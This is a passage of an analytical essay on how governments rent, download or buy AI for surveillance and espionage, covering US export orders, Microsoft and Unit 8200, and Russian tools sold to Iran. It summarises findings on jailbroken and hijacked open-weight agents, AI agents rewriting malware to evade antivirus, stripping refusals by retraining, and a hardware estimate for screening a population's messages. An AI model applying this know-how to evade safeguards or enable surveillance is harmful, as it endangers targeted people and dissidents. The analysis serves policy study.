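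Mayer Brown considered both a stretch. The department had never before treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power. The rule about military intelligence listed specific countries, whereas the letter covered Canadians and Germans as well as Russians. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

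On 26 June, a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for certain "trusted partners", including their foreign staff. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available worldwide again on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. The department said it could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

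The episode shows how quickly a government that rents American AI can lose access to it. The department sent one letter, and the models were unavailable by the end of the day. A cut-off does not require a new law, a public consultation or the cooperation of other countries. The reporting condition also means that the US government may hear from Anthropic when a foreign government uses the models for an attack.

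The order was also blunt. The department cut off everyone, including Americans, to keep the models from a few hostile intelligence services, and it relented after 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. With such checks, Washington could limit the next order to a single country. It could already target a foreign ministry that has signed a contract in its own name, because the supplier knows which account to close. Officials who rent under other people's names would be much harder to cut off.

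Blunt orders also lead customers to look for other suppliers, because they fear the next order. In 2023, Egan and Heim warned that a complete ban on China's use of American cloud services would speed up its search for substitutes. In 2026, European lawmakers said that the EU had to secure its own AI.

The June order would also have done little about repression, because it did not cover Anthropic's older and cheaper models, which were the ones state surveillance agencies were using.

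### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The largest known case of a government using rented technology for surveillance involves Israel. Israel holds competitive elections, so it is not the kind of state that Amodei ranks third, but the case shows what a supplier can learn about a military customer. Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store, replay and analyse the phone calls of people in Gaza and the West Bank, according to *Guardian* reporting carried in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. The unit's staff had a slogan, "A million calls an hour", and the recordings took up as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre.

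The project started after Microsoft's chief executive met the unit's commander in 2021, and the *Guardian* and two Israeli partners revealed it on 6 August 2025. The Associated Press had described the Israeli military's use of Azure earlier that year, as SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products* recounts. Microsoft took its first step against the surveillance around four years after the meeting.

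Microsoft could not see what its customer had stored, or at least had promised not to look, and it learned more about that customer from a leak than from its own monitoring. The law firm it hired to investigate examined Microsoft's invoices, emails and internal documents but never opened the ministry's files. Even these records supported parts of the story, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the *Guardian* had sources with information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

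On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services. Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about six weeks before it lost the services. Israeli intelligence sources said that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented. Microsoft still sells software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation to the ministry, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

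Private companies, and not just governments, have kill switches over state surveillance, as Lawfare concludes from the case. But when Microsoft used its switch, Unit 8200 only had to change suppliers, and Microsoft acted only after bad press and pressure from its own employees and investors.

### Spies and police with ordinary accounts

Unit 8200 was openly a customer. In most other known cases, people signed up like anybody else and did not say whom they worked for.

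In mid-October 2025, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister. The plan included fake accounts and complaints from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI eventually banned the account, but the requests it describes span at least two weeks, and the user had also given ChatGPT reports on earlier operations.

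Those reports described a large organisation. One mentioned 300 operators in a single province and experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen models on local machines, so the user's colleagues had other models available. The Takaichi campaign failed. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit view counts, and the unit's own figures show that fewer than 150 of its 50,000 posts on Western platforms got more than 300 shares or comments. The harassment of Chinese dissidents was more serious. According to the user, operators posed as American immigration officers to frighten a critic who apparently lived in the United States.

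OpenAI mostly gained knowledge from this case. A Chinese official had used an American chatbot to edit confidential reports, and OpenAI could read them, check them against posts online and publish what it found. That helps the targets, but the refusal did not stop the campaign. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another set of banned accounts, also probably Chinese, used to write posts for a covert campaign against new American data centres.

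Anthropic's cases from 2026 are closer to the kind of repression Amodei fears, and one comes from Mali, an access state. A single consultant to the national security authorities there used Claude to build a system that gathers data from the country's mobile operators and compiles files on people. Anthropic discovered the work and banned the account, but Claude had already written the software, which was the difficult part. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that the government then installed the platform on its own machines and ran it with other models.

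In China, one intelligence office for religious affairs, using Claude, replaced many teams of analysts and produced thousands of investigations a month. It must have been using Claude for a while before Anthropic noticed, because reorganising an agency takes time. Other Chinese officials had Claude rate social media posts by political sensitivity and pick people for closer monitoring or coercive questioning. Anthropic caught one project before it was in use, when in June 2026 it banned an account that was building a commercial surveillance platform aimed at people in Iran and the Persian Gulf.

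Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios that AI makes this surveillance cheaper but doesn't much change whom governments target. He has also seen users switch to open models when Anthropic's safeguards or bans became too much trouble.

Rented models have also helped with espionage abroad. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company had detected that September. Less than a year later, the company wrote that every class of attacker it investigated, down to lone individuals, now worked in the same way. One of these attackers appears to be a Russian state group that public reports call Midnight Blizzard. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly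 in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether antivirus programs had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Before Anthropic stopped it, the group had copied mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

These reports can't be used to estimate how often suppliers catch a government, because they contain only cases that a supplier caught and chose to publish. Anthropic describes the cases it selected as notable rather than typical. It also says it found no misuse of Fable or Mythos in the period, apart from one case of distillation. The stronger safeguards on those models may have kept the spies out, but it is just as likely that the spies didn't need those models, given how much they managed with the older ones.

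In most of these cases the supplier knew who the user was or what the user was doing, but not both. Microsoft knew that its customer was the Israeli defence ministry but did not look at the data. OpenAI and Anthropic could read the requests but had to work out from them who the user was. A government can demand confidentiality in the contract if it rents openly, or spread the work over many small accounts if it rents secretly. A supplier would therefore learn both facts early only if the government were careless or unlucky.

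### Sales through Singapore

A supplier can also know who its customer is and sell anyway. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying advanced AI to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that the US government accuses of links with the Chinese military. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) calls Singapore a "side door", but the sales were legal because the subsidiaries had registered in a country where American companies may sell, and the Pentagon listing did not prohibit the sales.

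OpenAI had suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba in June but disclosed this only after the newspaper contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. Anthropic has a stricter policy and bars companies based on who owns them, wherever they are registered. The difference matters because an office in Singapore does not put a company beyond Beijing's reach. Someone who does business with Chinese AI companies told Fortune (2026) that researchers at some of those companies cannot leave China without informing the government.

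These customers come from a developer state, but other states could use the same route. A security ministry in an access state could buy through a contractor in a permitted country, and the supplier would see an ordinary foreign business. A state intelligence service could also use stolen credentials, which would disguise it even better. Anthropic describes criminals who took an AI access key from a company they had broken into and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their traffic appeared under the name of a genuine customer.

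Suppliers also have a commercial reason not to scrutinize their customers too closely. Fortune describes Asia and the Pacific as a huge untapped market for American AI companies, and a supplier that turns a customer away may lose the revenue to a rival, as Microsoft perhaps did to Amazon. Under stricter law, companies would no longer make this decision themselves. The Singapore sales revived an American debate about whether to restrict AI models the way Washington already restricts chips, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

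New law would help only against governments that Washington wants to stop. Both powers behind the June order concern American national security, not how a government treats its own people. An ally that rents a model to spy on its dissidents does not threaten American security. If the supplier's government approves of the customer, or prefers not to ask how it uses the model, the only controls left are the company's own rules and journalists who discover violations.

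### Foreign guards

Renting AI can also endanger rulers. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, begins with the long-standing problem that dictators need competent subordinates, but these are also the people best placed to organise a coup. Dictators therefore tend to appoint loyal but mediocre officials, and the state works badly. AI seems to offer a way out because it can do a capable official's work and has no ambitions.

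Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier doubt that this would free the ruler, who would still need engineers to build and maintain the software and could not judge their work. The engineers would decide which threats the system flags and what it reports to the ruler. If a rival marched on the capital, they could side with him by delaying the warnings a few hours. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected the emperors and eventually auctioned off the empire. Their evidence that rulers feel dependent on such people comes from Russia, where the government offered technology workers subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription after many of them fled in 2022. This shows how much the Kremlin needs its engineers, but not that any of them has plotted against it.

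Most autocracies cannot build frontier models, so Gunitsky expects their digital praetorians to be foreigners. His main example is the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and Oracle will operate a giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi under American law. Rulers have hired foreign guards for centuries. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down revolts.

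Rulers usually hire foreigners because foreigners have no local faction to join. An American engineer in Abu Dhabi has no relative with a claim to the throne and nothing to gain from a palace coup, and the contract may end if the ruler falls. In this respect, a rented system is safer for a ruler than one maintained by ambitious compatriots.

But a mercenary battalion takes orders from the ruler who pays it, whereas OpenAI's staff work for a company that has to obey the US government. A local engineer who wanted to disable the ruler's AI would have to plot in secret and risk prison or death, while an American supplier that cut off service would be following the law, as Anthropic was in June. A foreign supplier can also see what a government sends to its model. The Chinese official who used ChatGPT as an editor ended up in a public report, and a government that ran its daily business through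 a rented model would expose far more.

Rulers' dependence on foreign AI may not help the people they repress. Washington has influence over a government that depends on American AI, but it may prefer to use that influence to keep the government away from Chinese suppliers or to secure military cooperation. A superpower that wants a stable ally has little reason to cut off the AI that the ally's police use. Gunitsky's argument gives rulers a reason to worry about renting AI, but their subjects would benefit only if the supplier or its government acted on their behalf.

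The more a state relies on a rented model, the more its ruler has to fear from losing access. Mali lost Claude and carried on with something else, because it had used Claude to build one system and could run that system without it. The Emirates plan to rely on AI much more heavily. Their prime minister announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. If those agents ran on American models, a cut-off as sudden as the one in June could bring government offices to a standstill. A ruler could keep a downloaded model in reserve, but would then need local engineers to run it, and they are the people Gunitsky and Schneier warned about.

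## Do downloadable models remove the difference?

A government that fears losing access to a hosted model can download one instead. In December 2026 the best downloadable models were about three months behind the best hosted ones, and no supplier controls what a government does with its copy. For repression at home, downloading a model removes most of the difference between China and an access state, because a few hundred chips are enough to sort every text message in a small country. More of the difference remains for power abroad, because the government's copy is older than the models the leading laboratories use and the government cannot build the next one.

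### What a government can do with the weights

Suppose a security ministry wants to find the president's critics by reading the country's text messages. If it downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, it needs nobody's consent, and it doesn't have to give its name or explain how it will use the model.

A ministry that has downloaded a model could keep using it even if the developer went bankrupt or stopped publishing models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall.

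The ministry can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses requests. This takes a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

Once a government has downloaded a model, the supplier loses every control it would have over a hosted one. Amodei fears that governments could seize data centres, but a ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't need to. If that model is good enough, his description of the risk as "lesser" applies only to governments that choose hosted models.

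### How far behind are the best open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale.

On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. This gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open-weight model. Other major open-weight models were further behind at release, DeepSeek's R1 by 130 days and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, by 175.

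The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of cyber capabilities compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The top open-weight model in October 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that two slightly older Chinese models were four to seven months behind. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

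Some of these figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, or the questions may have been in the training data. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. A government that can order its laboratories to share unreleased models is further ahead of one that relies on downloads than his figures suggest.

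The gap also depends on the task. The Wire China (2026) reports that within a day of its release in July, Kimi K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for frontend coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the same model was far behind the leading American models when the British and American institutes tested it on offensive cyber tasks.

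A gap of a few months between models can matter a great deal in a cyberattack, since a target with the newer model can find and fix its own flaws first, but a target that is slow to install fixes benefits little. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful offensive capabilities from malicious actors.

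The gap between open and closed models hardly matters for surveillance. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by how long their tasks would take a person. Closed models can do jobs of 8 to 12 hours, and open models reach that level about four months later, but Mozilla says that either kind will do for shorter jobs. Deciding whether a text message criticises the president takes a person only a few seconds. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate of the lag is close to the four-month average that Epoch AI found for general capability in 2026.

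### What open-weight models refuse

In the best-known test of refusals in open-weight models, published by NIST in 2025, a jailbroken R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests and American models with 8%. The same evaluation found that AI agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions from outsiders trying to hijack them. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. A security service that gave such an agent access to its files would make those files easier for foreign spies to reach.

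Newer Chinese models have improved in some ways. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in 2026 and found it potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But GLM-5.2 still helped develop cyber exploits, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. It refused none of the tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI, which included offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with possible military uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Kimi K3 also assisted with offensive cyber operations in the British and American test.

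These results matter most for criminals and amateurs, who use a model without modifying it. A government with competent engineers can remove a model's refusals, however often it originally refused, and CAISI points out that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust. The published results also do not cover requests to sort messages or compile files on citizens. A model might do that work without retraining, because much of it looks like ordinary office work.

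### Reading the messages of 10 million people

A state can have a model's weights without being able to run the model on a whole population. The chips have to hold all of the model's parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, in memory. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights fill 14 chips. A standard server contains eight, so one copy of the model needs two servers, which leaves a little memory for the text it is working on. Storing each parameter in half a byte would fit the model into one server but make it slightly less accurate. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need five servers at one byte each.

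A ministry could easily buy that much hardware, but one copy can process only a limited amount of text per second. Suppose 10 million people each send 50 messages a day, averaging 100 tokens per message (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). That makes 500 million messages and 50 billion tokens a day, or about 580,000 tokens a second.

In early 2025 DeepSeek published figures for the servers that ran its V3 and R1 models. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and on average read about 74,000 tokens a second or wrote about 15,000. More than half of the text they read was repeated text that they had already processed and stored. Private messages are mostly new, so a more realistic reading speed is about 32,000 tokens a second, and at that speed the ministry would need 18 servers. Ergo uses about 55 billion parameters for each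 token, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek's models, which raises the number of servers to about 27. Writing a short label for each message, such as "harmless" or "critical of the army", would take another three servers.

The total is about 30 servers, or 240 chips. The same method gives rough figures for larger jobs:

| Job | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Label every message from 10 million people | 30 | 240 |
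| Also write 1,000 tokens of reasoning about one message in a hundred | 36 | 290 |
| Write 1,000 tokens of reasoning about every message instead | 600 | 4,900 |
| Label every message from 100 million people | 300 | 2,400 |

These are averages, and the true numbers could easily be two or three times higher or lower. People send more messages in the evening than at night, but a ministry that can wait until morning can spread out the work. It could also use newer chips, or a smaller model for the first reading. Labelling messages is repetitive, and the newsletter Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly adopt open models for repetitive tasks.

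A cluster of 240 chips would cost about $15 million at the price per chip implied by DePue's estimate for the largest Chinese training cluster. It would also have less than a third of the roughly 760 H100s at which the American rule of November 2026 starts to apply to data centres serving Chinese companies. A limit designed for training runs would therefore not cover a cluster that could screen a small country's messages. Chip controls would do more to stop a government that wanted to use its model for lengthy reasoning about every citizen.

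The ministry would still have to obtain the messages. It can order phone companies to hand over ordinary texts, but a language model does not break the encryption of an app such as Signal.

### What a download does not give

An access state can fine-tune a downloaded model for its own language, laws and police files, which may make it much better at a particular job. But the state cannot bring last year's model up to the level of this year's without a new training run, and few access states have the engineers to do one.

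Most governments therefore have to wait for others to publish a better model. Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. A government that relies on downloaded models will rarely be the first to have a new way of attacking computer networks or planning a war. If developers stopped releasing open models, it would fall further behind every month.

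The government's hold over its own people would weaken much less. A model that can pick out messages criticizing the government in 2026 can still do so in 2030, although the government may have to retrain it as people invent new slang to avoid detection. The government would mainly need spare parts and replacement chips, and export controls could limit its supply of both.

### Is China closing its best models?

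Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing and a few Chinese companies largely decide what other governments can download. In spring 2026 Alibaba released two new Qwen models only as hosted services, and Zhipu kept its GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this shift to the companies' need to make money. A customer who can download the best model for free has less reason to pay for it.

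Security is another possible reason. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that, as open models improved, policy analysts warned in July 2026 that China might soon impose new restrictions. *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicted on 1 October that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

Two weeks later China's ministries proposed the export controls on AI described earlier. Stan reports that the draft sets three thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed the parameter threshold. The ranking threshold could matter even more, because on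 the list that Mozilla used in September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. The draft would therefore restrict the Chinese models that a foreign government would most like to download.

The draft would ban exports, rather than restrict them, only in narrower cases, such as models trained on what China classes as "core data". Models that are already public are exempt, so Beijing can stop a model only before its release. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply, without actually doing so.

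So far the releases have continued. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have been predicting a crackdown since January 2025. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft controls appeared, while the public consultation was still open.

China also has good reasons to keep publishing its models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists among them prestige, influence abroad and the chance to undercut American laboratories' revenue. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. In a conference speech in July, Xi Jinping said that China should encourage open source, but he also warned about the pace of AI.

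The most likely outcome is that Chinese companies will publish many good models but only sell access to some of the best. American restrictions on their chip supply could also slow the open releases, and any delay at Moonshot would also delay the governments that download its models.

Even if China stopped releasing models entirely, new downloadable models would still be available. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, and on 3 December it was about six months behind the frontier by Raschka's measure. A downloader that lost access to new Chinese models would at first go from three months behind the frontier to six. Its supply would then depend on American companies and the US government, which considered banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. More than 150 companies have signed a letter in favour of open-weight models. The version published by Microsoft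 (2026) argues that these models give Americans more control over the technology they rely on.

### Dissidents with open-weight models

Dissidents, like governments, want AI that no outsider can monitor. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident planning a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her plans, and a government can demand them or a spy can steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, the plans never leave it. She also doesn't need a credit card from an accepted bank, a requirement that Gladstein argues excludes billions of people from closed models, especially under authoritarian governments.

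Running a downloaded model privately protects an activist as well as a security ministry. On OpenAI's hosted models, the monitoring that let the company expose a Chinese smear campaign would also let it read an activist's plans, and its staff would have to decide which user deserved protection.

Gladstein and the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, have spent two years helping activists use AI. The activists have built online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet is down. These examples come from Gladstein's own experience, and some may not have used open-weight models. In a newsletter, the foundation welcomes new open-weight models from Meta and Nvidia because they give dissidents an alternative to the Chinese models that dominate the field.

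The American Civil Liberties Union compares technologies more broadly, by whom they tend to favour. It suggests that the photocopier, which Soviet dissidents used to spread forbidden writing, may be more democratic by nature than a television station. But it adds that governments can cancel such an advantage, for example by having copiers mark each page so that investigators can trace it.

Open-weight models are harder to place on that scale because the state and its opponents can both use them but cannot afford the same hardware. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the personal agents that activists need. A copy of Ergo takes 16 chips, which would cost around $1 million at the price used above. A ministry can pay that to run a model a few months behind the frontier, but an activist is limited to models that run on a laptop.

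The activist also needs much less from a model. A ministry has to read half a billion messages a day to find her, while she may need only a leaflet, a translation and a plan for the next morning. A small model can help with those, and she would gain more from better small models than the ministry would from a slightly better large one.

Banning open weights would not take away the ministry's advantage. The ministry would keep its existing copies and the servers to run them, and the activist would lose the chance to get a better model for her laptop. A ban would do more to limit what governments can do to other countries, since it would stop them from downloading newer models for cyberattacks.

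## What changes when the supplier is itself authoritarian?

A government can also buy a finished surveillance system from another authoritarian state. The buyer's security service then needs fewer engineers than it would to adapt a downloaded model, and the supplier is unlikely to object when the police use the system to arrest dissidents. American AI companies have sometimes closed accounts linked to repression, so buying from an authoritarian supplier removes a check, though an unreliable one.

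A state that buys AI from an authoritarian supplier may become vulnerable to pressure from the supplier's government. China has used trade to exert such pressure before. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it revoked the licences of two leading Canadian canola exporters after Canada detained Huawei's chief financial officer in 2018. If a foreign police force relied on Chinese AI, Beijing could threaten to cut off its access.

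How much an authoritarian supplier adds to the risk depends on what it sells and whether the buyer could have got it elsewhere. Almost all the evidence is about face recognition and phone interception, which many countries sell.

### Who buys surveillance AI from China?

For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) compiled a database of 1,636 international deals in face recognition and related surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. They started from the sources behind a 2019 report on AI surveillance, then searched company websites and news reports. Software extracted the seller, buyer and year of each deal, and research assistants checked the results.

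China was the largest exporter of surveillance AI with 250 deals, but that was only 15% of the total, and the United States had 215. The paper's main claim is that China has a comparative advantage in surveillance AI. Other exporters reach fewer countries with surveillance AI than with other advanced products, such as robots, and this gap is much smaller for China.

The authors then sorted the 100 largest economies by how democratic they are. The average country in each group made this many purchases over the whole period:

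| Seller | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI, but they are also richer. After allowing for wealth, distance and trade in other advanced products, researchers found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import the technology, especially from China. American exports showed no such pattern. Still, about three-quarters of the deals in the average autocracy or weak democracy were with sellers from countries other than China.

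These governments were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, as measured from worldwide news reports. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a Chinese deal that year rose by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. There was no similar rise in the years before or after the unrest, in purchases from the United States, or among mature democracies.

### What the study can establish about cause

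The timing suggests that unrest leads governments to buy surveillance AI. The study has much less evidence on whether the purchases make a country more repressive. Elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese systems during unrest, but the authors think the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control. Such governments also bought more Chinese weapons in those years. Election quality declined similarly where governments bought American surveillance AI during unrest, although that estimate is less certain.

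Only 1 of the 21 countries that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later became a full democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that bought less. That is too few countries to show that the technology kept anyone in power, and rulers already determined to stay may have bought more of it.

The database also counts deals without recording how the police used what they bought, and it gives the value of only about 5% of the contracts. Because it relies on public sources, it would have missed sales that both sides kept secret. Two such sales, both from Russia to Iran, came to light through leaks.

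### Russian network controls for Ariantel

Ariantel is an Iranian mobile operator that sells service over other companies' networks. Iran's telecoms regulator requires direct access to every operator's systems, and Ariantel sought technology abroad that would let it comply. Citizen Lab's *You Move, They Follow* (2023) reconstructs its negotiations with foreign suppliers from leaked emails and technical documents.

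Ariantel chose Protei, a company founded in Russia, to supply core parts of the network, including deep packet inspection, which identifies kinds of traffic so that the operator can slow or block them. For billing and customer accounts, Ariantel chose PortaOne, a Canadian company whose software would also connect to the regulator's interception system. A British firm, Telinsol, appears to have helped with purchasing.

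If Iran built the system as planned, officials could list every phone near a chosen mast, look up a person's calls and movements, and force a phone onto a slow 2G connection. Protei's tests for Ariantel confirmed that its product could block particular apps or cut off all data. In 2021, after the tests, Ariantel asked Telinsol to arrange travel to Iran for Protei's trainers.

Citizen Lab found no signed contracts and could not tell how much of the system Iran built. Telinsol denied helping with surveillance and said it had rejected the project in 2019, although it was still exchanging emails with Ariantel and Protei in 2021. PortaOne first denied any dealings with Ariantel. It then said it had signed a contract with a Portuguese company, discovered that the company was a front for Ariantel, cancelled the deal and returned the money.

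Protei has since been linked to a larger Iranian operator. Global Voices' *Iran’s digital prison was built with the help of Russians* (2026) found the logo of Irancell, which runs the country's largest mobile network, on the client list of Protei's Jordanian company. Iran shut down almost the entire internet during protests in January 2026 and later restored access only to approved sites. Press reports said Protei helped build those controls, but did not establish whether it supplied hardware, training or something else.

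### Russian face recognition in Tehran

The evidence for the other transfer is stronger, because journalists obtained the contracts. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) reports that in August 2019 the Russian company NtechLab authorised an Iranian start-up, Rasad, to install its face recognition software, FindFace. Kama, an Iranian company run by a member of the Revolutionary Guards, later took over Rasad's role. The Guards led the crackdown on the January 2026 protests.

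In November 2020 Kama sold a licence to BPO, a supplier that the journalists describe as a front for secret government purchases. The licence cost about €80,000, had no end date, and covered searches of recorded video for up to 100 million faces. A second contract, in 2021, covered live identification through 200 cameras for about €180,000. An internal Kama document confirms that the Revolutionary Guards and the intelligence ministry used the software.

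FindFace can also identify a person's friends and relatives from the people they appear with on camera. Iranian security researcher Nima Fatemi assumes the authorities used it during the January protests, but nobody has been able to verify this inside Iran.

NtechLab does not list Iran among its customers, and the sale stayed secret for more than six years. The two BPO licences together cost less than €300,000, so it would be hard to price a poor government out of buying such software.

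### What keeps a buyer dependent

The Iranian purchases cover four kinds of supply, which give the supplier very different amounts of power over the buyer:

| What the buyer gets | Example | What happens if the supplier leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Network components of the kind Ariantel sought from Protei | It works until it breaks or becomes obsolete |
| Software | FindFace, on a licence with no end date | The buyer keeps it but may get no updates |
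| Training | The visit that Ariantel requested from Protei | Local staff keep what they learned |
| Continuing service | Outside experts watching Iranian networks for attacks | The service stops |

Only the continuing service gives the supplier something close to an American AI company's power to shut off a hosted model. That service can also let the supplier see into the customer's systems. *Unpacking Russian-Iranian Private-Sector Cyber Connections* (Sherman, 2026) describes how Iran approved three foreign companies in July 2024, one each from Russia, India and China, to detect and respond to cyberattacks inside the country. The Russian company, Positive Technologies, also works for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

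Iran may thus be letting a contractor of Russian intelligence watch its networks to keep other spies out. Sherman does not report that Positive Technologies has passed anything to the FSB, and the terms of its Iranian contracts are unknown. But the arrangement would give Moscow an opportunity to spy on Iran that selling a FindFace licence does not.

### Are Chinese language models following the cameras?

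FindFace matches faces and deep packet inspection sorts traffic. A frontier model can do many jobs that these tools can't, such as reading a dissident's letters or planning a cyberattack. It can also do some work that governments used to buy from specialists. Mali's consultant, for example, had Claude write a surveillance platform that might otherwise have come from a foreign vendor. As models improve, governments may depend less on companies like Protei and more on whoever supplies the model.

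China's lead in selling surveillance AI may not carry over to language models. Beraja and colleagues attribute the lead partly to Chinese police, who bought face recognition early and gave companies access to huge amounts of camera footage. That footage does not help a company build a better chatbot, and their data end in 2021, before chatbots were good enough for governments to buy.

By late 2026 there was little public evidence that Chinese companies were selling language models to foreign security services. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* asserts that China supplies Russia, Iran and North Korea with ready-made AI models, but it names no contract, model or agency. Anthropic describes Huawei and Alibaba data centres spreading across poorer countries, but this is an imagined scenario for 2028, and it does not mention security services as customers.

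The lack of documented sales does not show that there are none. FindFace reached Iran in secret, and a ministry can download Qwen without signing a contract that might later leak. Many authoritarian governments use foreign suppliers for their national AI projects, including American companies as well as Chinese ones, according to Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*. For instance, an Nvidia subsidiary invested in a Thai language model in 2025, and Thailand heavily censors criticism of its monarchy.

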